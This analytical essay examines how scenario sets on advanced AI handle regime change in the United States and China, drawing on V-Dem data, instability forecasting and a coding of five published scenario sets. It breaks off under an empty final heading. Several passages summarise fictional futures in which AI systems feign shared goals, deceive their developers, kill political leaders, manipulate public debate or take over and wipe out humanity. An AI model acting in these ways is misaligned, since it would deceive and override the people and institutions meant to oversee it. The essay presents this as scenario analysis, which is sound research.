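# Domestic Regime Type and Democratic Stability in Scenarios of Advanced AI

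## Regime type, backsliding and their place in a scenario

Scenarios of advanced AI describe possible futures in which AI systems take over much of the work that people now do, often including AI research. Governments, think tanks and AI researchers write them to prepare for decisions that must be made before the facts are known. The scenarios usually vary how fast AI improves, which companies lead, and how the United States and China compete, since the leading developers are in those two countries. They often leave both countries' political systems unchanged, with working courts and elections in the United States and the Chinese Communist Party in power in China. But political systems sometimes change within a decade, and a change in either country would alter who decides how companies and states build and use AI.

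A regime type is the set of rules by which a state's rulers gain, use and lose power. An election that replaces the president changes the government but not the regime. If the president loses and stays in office anyway, the regime has changed even though the government has not.

### Four classes of regime

Most states now hold some form of multiparty elections, so holding elections no longer separates democracies from autocracies. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) therefore classifies countries by how their institutions work in practice. It uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates nearly every country for every year since 1900. Individual ratings run from 0 to 4, and indices that combine many ratings run from 0 to 1.

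| Class | What defines it | Main cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty contest decides who holds the top office | 1 or less for multiparty elections to the executive or the legislature |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but irregularities or limits on parties protect the rulers | Above 1 for multiparty elections, but short of at least one democratic cut-off |
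| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections are free and fair in practice, and citizens can speak and organize | Above 2 for multiparty elections, above 2 for free and fair elections, above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index |
| Liberal democracy | In addition, courts and legislature restrain the executive and the law protects individuals | Above 3 for access to justice (men and women) and for transparent law enforcement, above 0.8 on the Liberal Component Index |

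A one-party state such as China is a closed autocracy. This category is too broad to capture some major changes of power. If a general or a rival faction took over the party-state (a state whose offices, army and courts answer to one ruling party) and held no competitive elections, China would still be a closed autocracy, even after what might be the largest political upheaval of the century.

The borders between the classes are also less sharp than they look in a table. Lührmann and colleagues concede that their numerical thresholds are arbitrary, and they mark countries whose margin of error crosses one. Macedonia scored 0.53 on the Electoral Democracy Index in 2016, just above the threshold for democracy, but the lower bound of its estimate was 0.48, just below it. About 12 percent of countries that year lay in the zone between democracy and autocracy, and the scheme agreed with six rival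 datasets on between 88.5 and 93.1 percent of the cases they shared. If a country "stops being a democracy in 2029" in a scenario, specialists with the real data might therefore well dispute the date.

Fewer people live in liberal democracies than under any other type of regime. About 7 percent of the world's population live in liberal democracies and 74 percent in autocracies, according to figures from V-Dem's 2026 report cited by Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group.

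### From expert ratings to the Liberal Democracy Index

Regime categories don't show changes too small to move a country from one category to another. V-Dem also publishes continuous scores that can show these changes, including the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both elections and limits on the power of those who win them.

V-Dem relies on expert judgment because, as it explains, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but assessing how far it does so takes someone who knows the country. Typically five experts rate each item for each country and year. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), about 85 percent of them are academics, and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. Each expert picks a category on an ordered scale. A statistical model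 then treats the ratings as imperfect signs of one underlying quantity, and estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly each reads the scale. To compare experts, the model uses ratings from those who cover several countries or who rate the same invented cases. It produces a best estimate of the underlying quantity and a range that has a 68 percent probability of containing it.

The liberal part of the index draws on 23 such items. WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*, an entry in a database at the University of Bremen, lists 14 on equality before the law and individual liberty, five on judicial constraints on the executive and four on legislative constraints. V-Dem turns each group into a score between 0 and 1 and averages the three into a liberal component, L. With P for the Electoral Democracy Index, the formula is:

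LDI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The first two terms let strength in one part make up for weakness in the other. The product, which carries half the weight, penalizes a country that is weak in either. V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for elections and a perfect score on the liberal component would score 0.5 overall.

A hypothetical country scores 0.8 for elections and 0.9 on each of the three liberal parts, which gives it an index of 0.72. If the executive stops obeying the courts and only the judicial score falls, to 0.3, the liberal component drops to 0.7 and the index to 0.60, even though the election score is unchanged. The country also stops being classed as a liberal democracy, because its liberal component is now below the cut-off of 0.8.

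Such scores have limits that matter when writing a scenario. They cover whole years and come out the following spring, so a crisis in 2028 would first appear in the scores published in spring 2029. V-Dem regards a change as significant only when the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates do not overlap. Its model can correct for one expert who is harsher than the others, but an error shared by all the experts on a country would mostly remain in the scores. That possibility is relevant to any argument about the fall in United States scores since 2025.

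### Ways in which a regime changes

An index shows how far a country has moved but reveals little about how it got there. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) defined backsliding broadly, as the state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, and identified six varieties. Open-ended coups, coups by elected executives against their own constitutions, and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. Coups whose leaders promise elections, executive aggrandizement, and subtle manipulation of elections long before the vote had persisted or spread. Later writers have mostly reserved "backsliding" for gradual weakening by elected leaders. That narrower sense is more useful here because it separates slow erosion from sudden seizure of power.

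A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. In 2006 Thailand's army removed the elected government of Thaksin Shinawatra and promised an election, which it held in December 2007. It took power again in May 2014, this time without promising an election. Such promises have become the norm, accompanying 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards, by Bermeo's count. Her coup figures stop at 2014, before the series of military takeovers in the Sahel that began in 2020, so her finding that coups were in decline describes an earlier period.

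In a self-coup, a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution and concentrates power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders remove the checks on their power one at a time, with no single day of rupture. They act through votes or legal decrees, so each step can pass for the will of the people. Turkey is Bermeo's main example. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Opposition to such measures tends to be scattered, since changes to electoral commissions or judicial councils seem too arcane to draw mass protests,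 and the leader often has a real majority behind him.

Authoritarian consolidation may follow, in which an autocratic ruler or party becomes harder to remove. Bermeo's six do not include it because she studied how democracies are lost. Göbel treats consolidation as a deliberate state project and argues that autocracies last longer when they replace coercion with organization, regulation and the management of public debate, which cost less than crackdowns and solve more problems. Fiji is a small-scale example. Frank Bainimarama led a coup in 2006 and ruled by decree for more than seven years, and then his party won the 2014 election with 59 percent of the vote.

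Bermeo thought gradual erosion was easier to reverse than a coup because some elections and independent groups survive it. One of her hopeful signs at the end of 2015 was the opposition's supermajority in Venezuela's legislature, but Nicolás Maduro's government then stripped the legislature of its powers. Reversal is therefore possible, but a scenario writer should not assume it.

### How a scenario set is made

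A scenario set contains several scenarios built together so that a reader can compare them. The comparison depends on which factors the writers vary.

In the classic method, planners first identify driving forces, the trends and decisions that could shape the outcome. They rank these by impact and uncertainty. Forces that rank high on both are called critical uncertainties, and the planners choose two of them as axes. If one axis is the speed of AI progress and the other is rivalry or cooperation between great powers, the combinations give four futures. Anything the planners consider settled or unimportant to the question stays the same in all four.

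Two axes are few for a subject like AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used a method called morphological analysis to build its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which it finished in April 2025. Its researchers started from 25 parameters and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The researchers checked pairs and triplets of answers and threw out the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten narratives, which they revised with a panel of 20 outside experts. They did not assign probabilities to the results.

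Cutting the parameters from 25 to nine determines what the scenario set can show. Each parameter had to matter to high-stakes decisions and be as causally independent of the others as possible, neither too far "upstream" nor too far "downstream". The researchers excluded the 2024 presidential election as upstream because they judged that it worked mainly through factors such as export controls and rivalry with China. They excluded a public backlash against AI for a similar reason. Both choices are defensible as ways to keep the set small. Even if the election had been included, it would have varied who governs the United States but not the rules of government.

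### Four treatments of one event

A set of scenarios can include regime type in four ways. It can be fixed, staying as it is today in every scenario. It can be exogenous, changing for reasons unconnected with AI, and the change may then affect AI. It can be endogenous, with AI causing the change. Or influence can run in both directions, so that AI changes the regime and the new regime changes AI policy.

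Suppose that in 2028 a court orders the United States government to take back 20,000 dismissed civil servants, and the executive ignores the order. This event doesn't fit neatly into any of Bermeo's types. Aggrandizement works through legal forms, whereas here the executive defies a court. A self-coup suspends the whole constitution, which a single act of defiance does not do. How to classify the event therefore depends on what happens next in the scenario.

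- Held fixed: In 2028 the executive ignores the order for six weeks, until the Supreme Court repeats it and the executive gives way. Courts, Congress and elections go on working as before, in this scenario and in every other one of the set.
- Exogenous: In 2028 the executive ignores the order because the president has long promised voters a smaller civil service, and Congress lets the refusal stand. The weakened courts later fail to enforce a rule on testing the most capable AI systems, though AI had no part in weakening them.
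- Endogenous: In 2028 the executive ignores the order because AI agents already do the dismissed workers' jobs, so that their absence costs it nothing. The courts lose their hold on the executive, while AI development follows the path that the authors laid down for it beforehand.
- Two-way: In 2028 the executive ignores the order because AI agents already do the dismissed workers' jobs, and with the courts out of the way it scraps the testing rule for AI that the government buys. Cheaper and less tested agents then take over more of the state's work, and the executive can ignore the next order at even lower cost.

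An exogenous shock to the regime is easy to write and makes a good stress test, since it shows whether a plan for governing AI survives a lawless executive. It cannot show whether a decision about AI would make that executive more or less likely. An endogenous change can, but only with evidence for the causal link, and much of the case for such links rests on systems and institutions that do not yet exist. The two-way version comes closest to how politics and technology have usually interacted, but it is the hardest to check because a small error in either link grows with each pass through the loop. It also conflicts with the demand for causally independent parameters, since the regime both drives AI policy and results from AI.

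There are good reasons to hold a regime fixed. One more yes-or-no question would have doubled the Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations to 1,024. A scenario set about chip supply over the next 18 months may lose little by assuming that the constitution will not change, and officials may find it awkward to circulate a document in which their own government defies the courts. But a factor held fixed cannot appear among the risks that a set reveals. Readers who compare the futures will find that the outcome depends on alignment, China or which company leads, because those are the things that differ. Plans will not have been tested against a government that ignores its judges, and readers may easily mistake the omission for a forecast of stability.

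## How general political forecasting models regime change

Forecasters studied coups, revolutions and failing democracies long before scenarios of advanced AI existed. Government analysts have mostly written narratives that trace a plausible chain of events in which a regime weakens or recovers as part of a larger story about the world. Political scientists have mostly used data on past breakdowns to estimate base rates, meaning how often regimes have broken down.

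### Regimes in Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is a prominent official example of the narrative method. The council does long-range analysis for the US intelligence community, and it had published a Global Trends report every four years since 1997 to help each administration plan its strategy. The 2021 report presents five possible futures rather than predictions. They represent the council's own view, not the coordinated position of the intelligence agencies.

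The National Intelligence Council's chapter *Scenarios for 2040* bases its five futures on three uncertainties: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. Regime type is not one of the three, but regimes do change within the scenarios, and technology plays some part in each.

| Scenario | Democracies | Autocracies | Part played by technology |
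|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Public trust returns; Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria fully embrace democracy | Repression and stagnation weaken the regimes in China and Russia | Advances in AI, biotechnology and other fields start the boom that restores trust |
| A World Adrift | Polarization, deadlock and wild policy swings | China adapts better and becomes the largest economy by 2030 | Social media shapes the polarization; technology solves little |
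| Competitive Coexistence | Stay democratic and rally behind their governments | China keeps its state-directed system | Surveillance supports control in one bloc; information flows freely in the other |
| Separate Silos | States mix democratic and authoritarian elements | China and Iran reinforce their internet barriers | AI, energy technology and 3D printing help make closed blocs viable; innovation later withers |
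| Tragedy and Mobilization | Green parties win elections after a global famine | The Chinese Communist Party stays in power and backs climate action | Online rumors set off violence; states later invest in food and energy technology |

Only the first of the National Intelligence Council's five stories traces a full path from technology to the health of democracy. In it, research networks that grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic make breakthroughs, productivity rises, richer states deliver better services and fight corruption, and citizens trust their institutions again. AI is one of several technologies in this story, so it is unclear how much of the recovery depends on it. The path leads only toward more democracy. None of the five stories shows AI helping an elected leader escape the control of courts or a legislature.

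The stories also rest on opposite claims about how repression affects China. In the first, it drives scientists abroad and stifles innovation. In the second, the National Intelligence Council credits China's success partly to "a political system that repressed competing voices". Both mechanisms are plausible, and a set of scenarios can reasonably include both. But the writers chose the mechanism that fit each story, so comparing the two cannot show which is more likely.

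Neither of the two leading AI powers clearly changes its regime in any of the five scenarios in Global Trends 2040. Separate Silos comes closest, but the National Intelligence Council writes only that "states" adopt mixed political models, without specifying whether the United States is one of them. In Tragedy and Mobilization, unrest brings down unnamed "leaders and regimes" and kills thousands of people in Philadelphia in three days, yet American elections continue. In an essay for the consultancy SMA, a former chair of the council thought that an earlier edition, Global Trends 2015, had held up "pretty well" except for too much straight-line projection. For 2040, the former chair bet on a future close to Competitive Coexistence, in which both political systems stay as they are.

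The Strategic Futures Group, the National Intelligence Council office that wrote Global Trends, closed in 2025. The council's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced in August that it would eliminate the group as part of a restructuring, while the council itself would continue. ODNI accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda in a draft of the 2025 edition and of breaking professional standards of analysis, but its fact sheet on the restructuring gives no examples from the draft. Former officials instead told The New York Times that the group was eliminated because the report's warnings about climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats their account.

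### Forecasting sudden breakdown

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with CIA funding, used statistical methods to forecast instability. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode began in 1.9 percent of the roughly 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year) in that period.

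That figure covers civil wars and mass killings as well as what the team calls adverse regime changes. Forty-four episodes were regime changes alone, and 71 more combined several kinds of event. The yearly rate of regime change was therefore between about 0.6 percent, if none of the 71 included one, and about 1.5 percent, if all of them did.

These rates depend on the definition of adverse regime change, which in most cases is a fall of at least six points within three years on the Polity scale, a 21-point rating from autocracy to democracy. State collapse, radical revolution and the contested break-up of a country also count. Executive aggrandizement can happen too slowly to be counted. A country can be listed as unstable without its rulers losing power, as with China, which appears in the team's list for 1956–59, 1966–75 and 1988–98 although the Communist Party governed throughout.

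Goldstone and colleagues borrowed their method from medicine, where researchers compare patients who have a rare disease with similar people who do not. They took the 117 onsets with usable data and matched each to three stable countries from the same region and year. Then they looked at conditions two years before the onset. After testing a large number of variables they kept four:

- regime type, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
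- infant mortality relative to the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighboring states
- severe state-led discrimination against a minority

Regime type was by far the most powerful predictor. The odds of an adverse regime change (the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it does not) were highest in partial democracies with factionalism, where polarized blocs compete for power without compromise. Their odds were 157 times those of full autocracies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 1,164. Full democracies had 3.5 times the odds of full autocracies, but this estimate is too uncertain to establish a difference.

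The political scientist James Vreeland objected to using factionalism to forecast civil war. Polity's coders consider low-level violence when they decide whether a country is factional, so a forecast based on that rating partly uses existing violence to predict later violence. Goldstone's team responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

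Inequality, inflation, recession and public debt were not significant once the four inputs were included. This counts against scenarios in which mass unemployment from AI directly causes democracy to collapse, with no account of how parties and elites respond. It does not rule them out, because infant mortality probably already reflects much of the variation in living standards, and the data contain no economic shock that resembles the rapid automation of most office work.

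The team tested the forecasts by working out what an analyst would have predicted for each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data available before that year. Of 21 onsets, 18 came in countries that the analyst would have ranked in the riskiest fifth of the world two years earlier. That fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset. A country in it therefore had about a 7 percent chance of an onset in a given year, compared with 0.3 percent for other countries. A government could use such a ranking to decide which countries to watch, but more than nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

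*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model and found that its accuracy peaked in the decade the original team used to test it and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. Similar models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had the same problem. The paper concludes that the drivers of instability change over time. Coefficients estimated from 1955–2003 data may therefore not hold in a period of advanced AI.

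### Forecasting gradual change

V-Dem forecasts adverse regime transitions, which it defines as a fall to a lower class on the Regimes of the World scale within two years. This definition covers some declines too small to meet the six-point fall in Polity score that Goldstone's team required. A liberal democracy that becomes an electoral democracy counts, for example, and a country whose executive stops obeying the courts could count too. The forecasters train machine-learning models on a few hundred indicators, most of them V-Dem's own, together with data on the economy, coups and conflict.

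International Futures, a simulation run at the University of Denver, covers most countries over many decades and links population, education, health, the economy, the environment and governance. It projects democracy scores that change gradually with development, so a user can compare scenarios in which a country is richer or poorer in 2050, but it does not predict when a coup might happen.

Climate researchers use a similar logic. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five standard futures that differ in population, education and income, and researchers use them to project emissions and how well countries could adapt to warming. The original pathways did not include numbers for governance. In 2020, Marina Andrijevic and her co-authors added them by estimating how the quality of government had changed with income and education in the past and extending that relationship along each pathway.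 Their projections measure how well a state works but give little information about who can remove its rulers, so a competent autocracy can score higher than a poor democracy.

None of the four approaches was designed to treat AI as a cause, and each would need something different before it could.

| Approach | Output | What AI would need to enter as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | Chance that instability begins in two years | A yearly measure of each country's exposure to AI, and enough onsets among exposed countries to estimate an effect |
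| V-Dem's transition forecasts | Chance of a fall in regime class within two years | The same measure, and training data from years in which exposure differed between countries |
| International Futures | Path of democracy and state capacity over decades | An equation from AI to the concentration of power, beside the indirect route through economic growth |
| Governance in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | Quality of government in each pathway | Pathways that differ in their use of AI, and evidence that rising income still improves government when few people earn it |

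The two-year lead also limits the first two. Their inputs describe a country before the forecast period began, so an AI milestone that arrives halfway through cannot affect the forecast.

The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 whose variables include polity type and world order. Each variable has several possible states, and researchers at the Canadian institute scored how strongly each state would promote or hinder every state of the other variables. This format could represent influence in both directions between polity type and world order. The researchers based their more than 1,800 judgments on data, published studies and expert knowledge. In models of this kind, a program then searches for combinations of states that support one another.

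In this format a regime can be both cause and effect, so the variables need not be independent, as they had to be for the Centre for Future Generations. Adding a variable for AI requires only a new row and column, but filling them in is harder. Someone must decide, for example, how strongly the automation of government work would favor autocracy, and the number entered would be an opinion about an event that has not happened.

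### What a multiplier does to a yearly risk

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in such a number. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose that a democracy runs a 3 percent risk of breakdown every year. Its chance of surviving four years is 0.97 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.885, so the risk over the whole period is 11.5 percent. Now suppose that AI systems become able to do most AI research at the end of the second year, and that this triples the yearly risk to 9 percent for the last two years:

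1 − (0.97² × 0.91²) = 0.221

The four-year risk rises to 22.1 percent. It nearly doubles rather than triples because the first two years are unaffected. If the milestone tripled the odds rather than the probability, the yearly risk after it would be 8.5 percent and the four-year risk 21.2 percent.

The starting figure matters as much as the multiplier. A yearly risk of 3 percent is at least twice the worldwide rate of adverse regime change in Goldstone's data. It looks even higher for a rich, long-established democracy, since no onset followed any of the country-years in the two lowest-risk tenths of the team's samples. A looser definition of regime change, such as any fall in V-Dem's regime class, would probably justify a higher figure. With a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, the same tripling gives 11.5 percent over four years, which is also the total for a 3 percent risk with no AI effect.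 Two forecasters can therefore agree on the total but disagree about whether AI raises the risk. With a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the tripling only moves the total from 2.0 to 3.9 percent.

The most direct evidence for a multiplier would come from comparing countries affected by the milestone with similar countries that were not. This is difficult with the matching method because Goldstone's team compared countries within the same year. A shock that reached all of them at once would cancel out, so researchers would have to rely on differences in exposure. Among 100 comparable, strongly exposed democracies, they should expect about six breakdowns in two years at an annual risk of 3 percent and about 17 at 9 percent, a difference large enough to notice. Two years without a breakdown in a single country, such as the United States, should barely change anyone's estimate, because the probability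 of that outcome is 94 percent at the lower risk and 83 percent at the higher one.

Researchers could also look for AI's effects on known risk factors. If AI-driven propaganda or a bitter fight over automation turned a full democracy into a partial democracy with factionalism, the odds ratios in Goldstone's study would imply about a 45-fold rise in the odds of an adverse regime change, so a factor of three would be cautious. But the estimate for factional democracies is very imprecise, and it may not reflect causation, because the countries that became factional may have differed in other ways that made them fragile. Much of the backsliding has also already happened by the time a country fits the category.

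The multiplier could also be smaller than one. If an AI boom restored trust in government, as in Renaissance of Democracies, and halved the yearly risk from the midpoint, the four-year total would fall to 8.7 percent. Forecasters could check for the early steps of this scenario within a few years by measuring economic growth and public trust.

No past coup has used AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials, so a forecaster has to estimate separately how AI would change the number of attempts and their success rate, then multiply the two effects. If AI doubled the number of attempts and multiplied their success rate by 1.5, the risk would triple. Historical records of coups can supply baselines for both, and tests of what AI systems can do for a small group can inform the estimate of AI's effect on the success rate. For AI's effect on the number of attempts, which depends on people's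 motives and opportunities, forecasters have to rely mostly on expert judgment.

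## What the main AI scenario sets assume about domestic politics

Unlike statistical forecasters, writers of AI scenarios can suppose that a regime changes and work out what follows without data on how often AI has had that effect. They seldom do. Of five published sets, none uses regime type as an axis, and none builds a future on a regime change unrelated to AI. Most of their futures leave the United States and China with their current political systems. In the others, AI causes the change, usually once it has become far more capable than people.

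### The five sets and their axes

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, uses a parameter method to build five scenarios, each with two endings, that run year by year to 2029 or 2032. The two axes are the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of advanced AI is. *The future of AI*, the online version of the study, describes concentration as the difference between one dominant developer and several competing ones. The axis therefore measures power among developers and doesn't specify who holds power inside a state.

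*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is possible and will be transformative. Its eight scenarios combine two degrees of centralization in AGI development with four outcomes: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose, or development stops. The team chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

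*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. The paper combines five rates of AI progress, two degrees of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. It selects five of the 30 combinations as scenarios for 2030 and splits one of them into two versions.

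The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who owns and can use it, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company as it automates AI research. It was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a single detailed timeline that splits in late 2027, when the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down to make its systems safer. Because the two scenarios are identical up to that decision, the set has no axes in the usual sense.

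### The coding

We code a scenario set as including a regime change only if the change happens within one of its scenarios. A tyranny that appears only in a list of risks does not count.

| Set | What varies | United States | China | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of AI progress, concentration of development | Unchanged in seven of ten endings; companies constrain it in one; AI systems come to run it in two | Unchanged in eight endings; a global government forms above it in one; the party leadership falls in one | Held fixed in seven endings, endogenous in two, one disputed |
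| Pavel and colleagues | Centralization of AGI development, who gains | One actor that gains or loses power | One actor that gains or loses power | Held fixed, with one possible exception |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Rate of progress, human control, number of developers | Unchanged in three futures; under company control in one; open to seizure by a faction in one; destroyed by AI in one | The same pattern | Held fixed in three futures, endogenous in two, one disputed |
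| UK Government Office for Science | Capability, ownership and access, safety, use, geopolitics | Unchanged | Unchanged | Held fixed |
| *AI 2027* | One decision, to race or to slow down | Elections continue but a small group controls the strongest AI, or AI takes over | Communist Party rule ends, or AI takes over | Endogenous |

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is not in the table because it recommends one path instead of comparing several. The plan depends on a verified deal between the United States and China that would have to outlast the leaders who sign it. Even an ordinary change of government can end such a deal. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran that it had signed three years earlier under another president. A change of regime in either country would be a harder test, because the new rulers might not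 consider themselves bound by their predecessors' agreements. The plan therefore needs political stability to succeed, but this should not be read as a forecast that stability will last.

### Futures in which nothing happens to the state

The British set is the easiest to classify because none of its five uncertainties concerns how a state chooses or removes its rulers. The geopolitical uncertainty is about relations between states.

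The RAND set also treats each country as a single player. If an American president gained sole control of AGI, ignored the courts and Congress, and then dominated China, Pavel and colleagues' scheme would group that future with others that empower the United States, including one in which the constitution works normally. The two would be very different for people living in the country. In the scenario titled "Authoritarian Advantage", the authoritarian state is China, which benefits from centralized development under its existing regime. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, which differ in whether democracies lead in AI, divide the world in a similar way.

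Seven of the ten endings by Özcan and colleagues leave the American and Chinese regimes unchanged. The "Arms Race" scenario is the most instructive of the seven because it puts both regimes under great strain. In 2026 the US president starts a secret program with the three leading AI companies, and only 200 people know the full truth about it. The government denies that the program exists, Congress learns very little from its hearings, and protesters demand transparency but get none. Chinese agents steal American models with an insider's help, and the United States damages the power supply of China's main AI site in a cyberattack. No court or legislature in the story stops the American program or is expected to.

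The Chinese side has a similar gap. By mid-2027 the Chinese Communist Party regards American dominance in AI as "a potential existential threat to the party", and this fear helps explain why its leader moves against Taiwan a year later. The regime's survival is a motive in the plot, but it is never in doubt, even in the ending where China is losing a war and its president gambles on striking American data centers. Defeat in war has brought down other autocracies, such as Argentina's military government after the Falklands war of 1982. The scenario could have included a rival Chinese faction that wanted to end the fighting, which might have changed how the war ended.

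A date in another ending suggests that domestic politics received little attention. In "Unstable Pause", the head of the leading AI company meets a "newly inaugurated" president in July 2031 and asks for permission to use a more powerful system. Regular inaugurations fall in January 2029 and January 2033, so a president who was new in July 2031 would have taken over after a death, resignation or removal. Any of these would be a major event in a country negotiating an AI pause with China, but none appears in the story. The date is probably a mistake, which is easy to make when presidents appear only to receive proposals.

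The assumption is explicit in the Canadian set. In one version of the "Hypercompetition" scenario, the American and Chinese governments each have one artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people in nearly every cognitive ability. Each country's executive controls its ASI through the military, with "the same level of oversight and balance of powers" as before, which in China means oversight by the Communist Party. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list "political context (especially among key AI powers)" among the variables they mostly left out or assumed implicitly, and they invite readers to vary these.

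The assumption fits badly with another part of the same report. For a world with only one ASI, the report warns that even the most established constitutional democracies may lack checks strong enough to stop a faction that controls both the ASI and the armed forces. It suggests that international control might protect citizens better, because rival military powers could threaten to retaliate against a takeover. But an executive that runs an ASI through the military, as in "Hypercompetition", already controls both the ASI and the armed forces. A foreign rival with its own ASI may deter that executive from attacking other countries, but it is much less clear why the rival would protect the executive's own courts and legislature.

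### Companies that constrain a government

In two futures, AI companies gain power over elected governments before or without a coup. The more detailed one is "Silicon Blackmail" by Özcan and colleagues. By mid-2027 three American companies control about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI, and businesses cannot easily do without them. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, the companies warn that they may have to cut the quality of their services or leave Europe. After months of negotiation, the EU waters down its proposal. In 2028 several American states propose audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring and lending. The companies threaten to stop operating in those states and offer to expand in friendlier ones, and no state wants to bear the cost alone. Lobbyists then tell Congress that aggressive regulation could lead to disruptions no administration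 would survive politically.

In this scenario, legislators by 2029 write rules so as not to provoke the companies. The coding rests on the statement that "elections still happen, opposition voices are heard, and civil liberties remain largely intact." Voters can still remove their rulers, who keep the legal power to regulate but have lost much of the practical power to do so. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index would probably hardly change, since it does not measure a company's ability to veto a law.

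If this counts as a regime change, it is the only clear two-way case in the five sets that happens before superintelligence. Dependence on AI weakens governments, which then drop their rules on AI, and this lets the companies keep the position that made governments dependent on them. Each step is ordinary enough for researchers to check, for example by looking for threats to withdraw AI services from a jurisdiction and then seeing whether its legislators changed their bills.

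The company version of "Hypercompetition" describes a much larger political change in fewer words. Five companies, two of them American and two Chinese, each have an ASI controlled by a small group, such as the chief executive and close colleagues. Governments either leave the companies alone or are, along with their armed forces, "effectively under the control of the AI companies." In the second case, the American constitution would no longer determine who rules, and China would no longer be a party-state because its army would answer to a company. This is clearly an endogenous regime change, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain it only by the general power that an ASI confers. They do not describe how a chief executive gets generals to obey, or how the Communist Party loses control of companies that it can close at will today.

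Their remedy is to bring AI companies under democratic state control before they reach ASI. If this succeeded, the result would resemble the state-run version of "Hypercompetition", in which the executive controls an ASI through the military. The policy makes it less likely that companies capture the state but more likely that the executive does. The report recommends safeguards against control by a single political or military leader, but it never tests them in the state-run scenario.

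### Change that arrives with superintelligence

Most of the remaining regime changes happen when AI systems already surpass people in almost everything. In "The Cognitive Revolution", an ending by Özcan and colleagues, the change is gradual and nobody seizes power. From 2030 AI systems help steer public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, while personalized entertainment draws people away from politics. By 2032 the systems consult people before making decisions but no longer act only in human interests, and a de facto global government is emerging. "The Cognitive Revolution" describes this as democracy evolving. A stricter description would be that citizens can still give advice but can no longer dismiss their rulers.

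In the same scenario's other ending, "Loss of Control", small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours in early 2032. Countries hold emergency elections, and the winners everywhere support the same enormous program of robot building. The killers turn out to be AI systems that had only pretended to share human goals. In China the party leadership falls to "a more liberal president who immediately repurposes the surveillance state", and the scenario includes no other detail about the end of Communist Party rule. Four months later a successor system built by the AIs starts to reshape the world, so the new Chinese government has little time to govern.

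*AI 2027* gives politics a larger role. In its slower ending, a small oversight committee of officials and company leaders controls the strongest AI, the United States holds an election in 2028, and a popular revolt aided by AI ends Communist Party rule in China. In the other ending, AI systems take over the world and wipe out humanity.

Scenarios that place regime change after superintelligent systems take charge can teach governments little about how it affects AI governance, because by then people govern very little. They treat regime change as a result of AI and rarely as a cause of later events. The years in which domestic politics could still alter the outcome are mostly calm. In the take-off scenario by Özcan and colleagues, AI automates desk work by 2028, unemployment surges in 2029 and a biological attack nearly succeeds. Protests follow, but no party or leader uses the crisis to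 weaken the courts or postpone an election.

### Where a second reader would disagree

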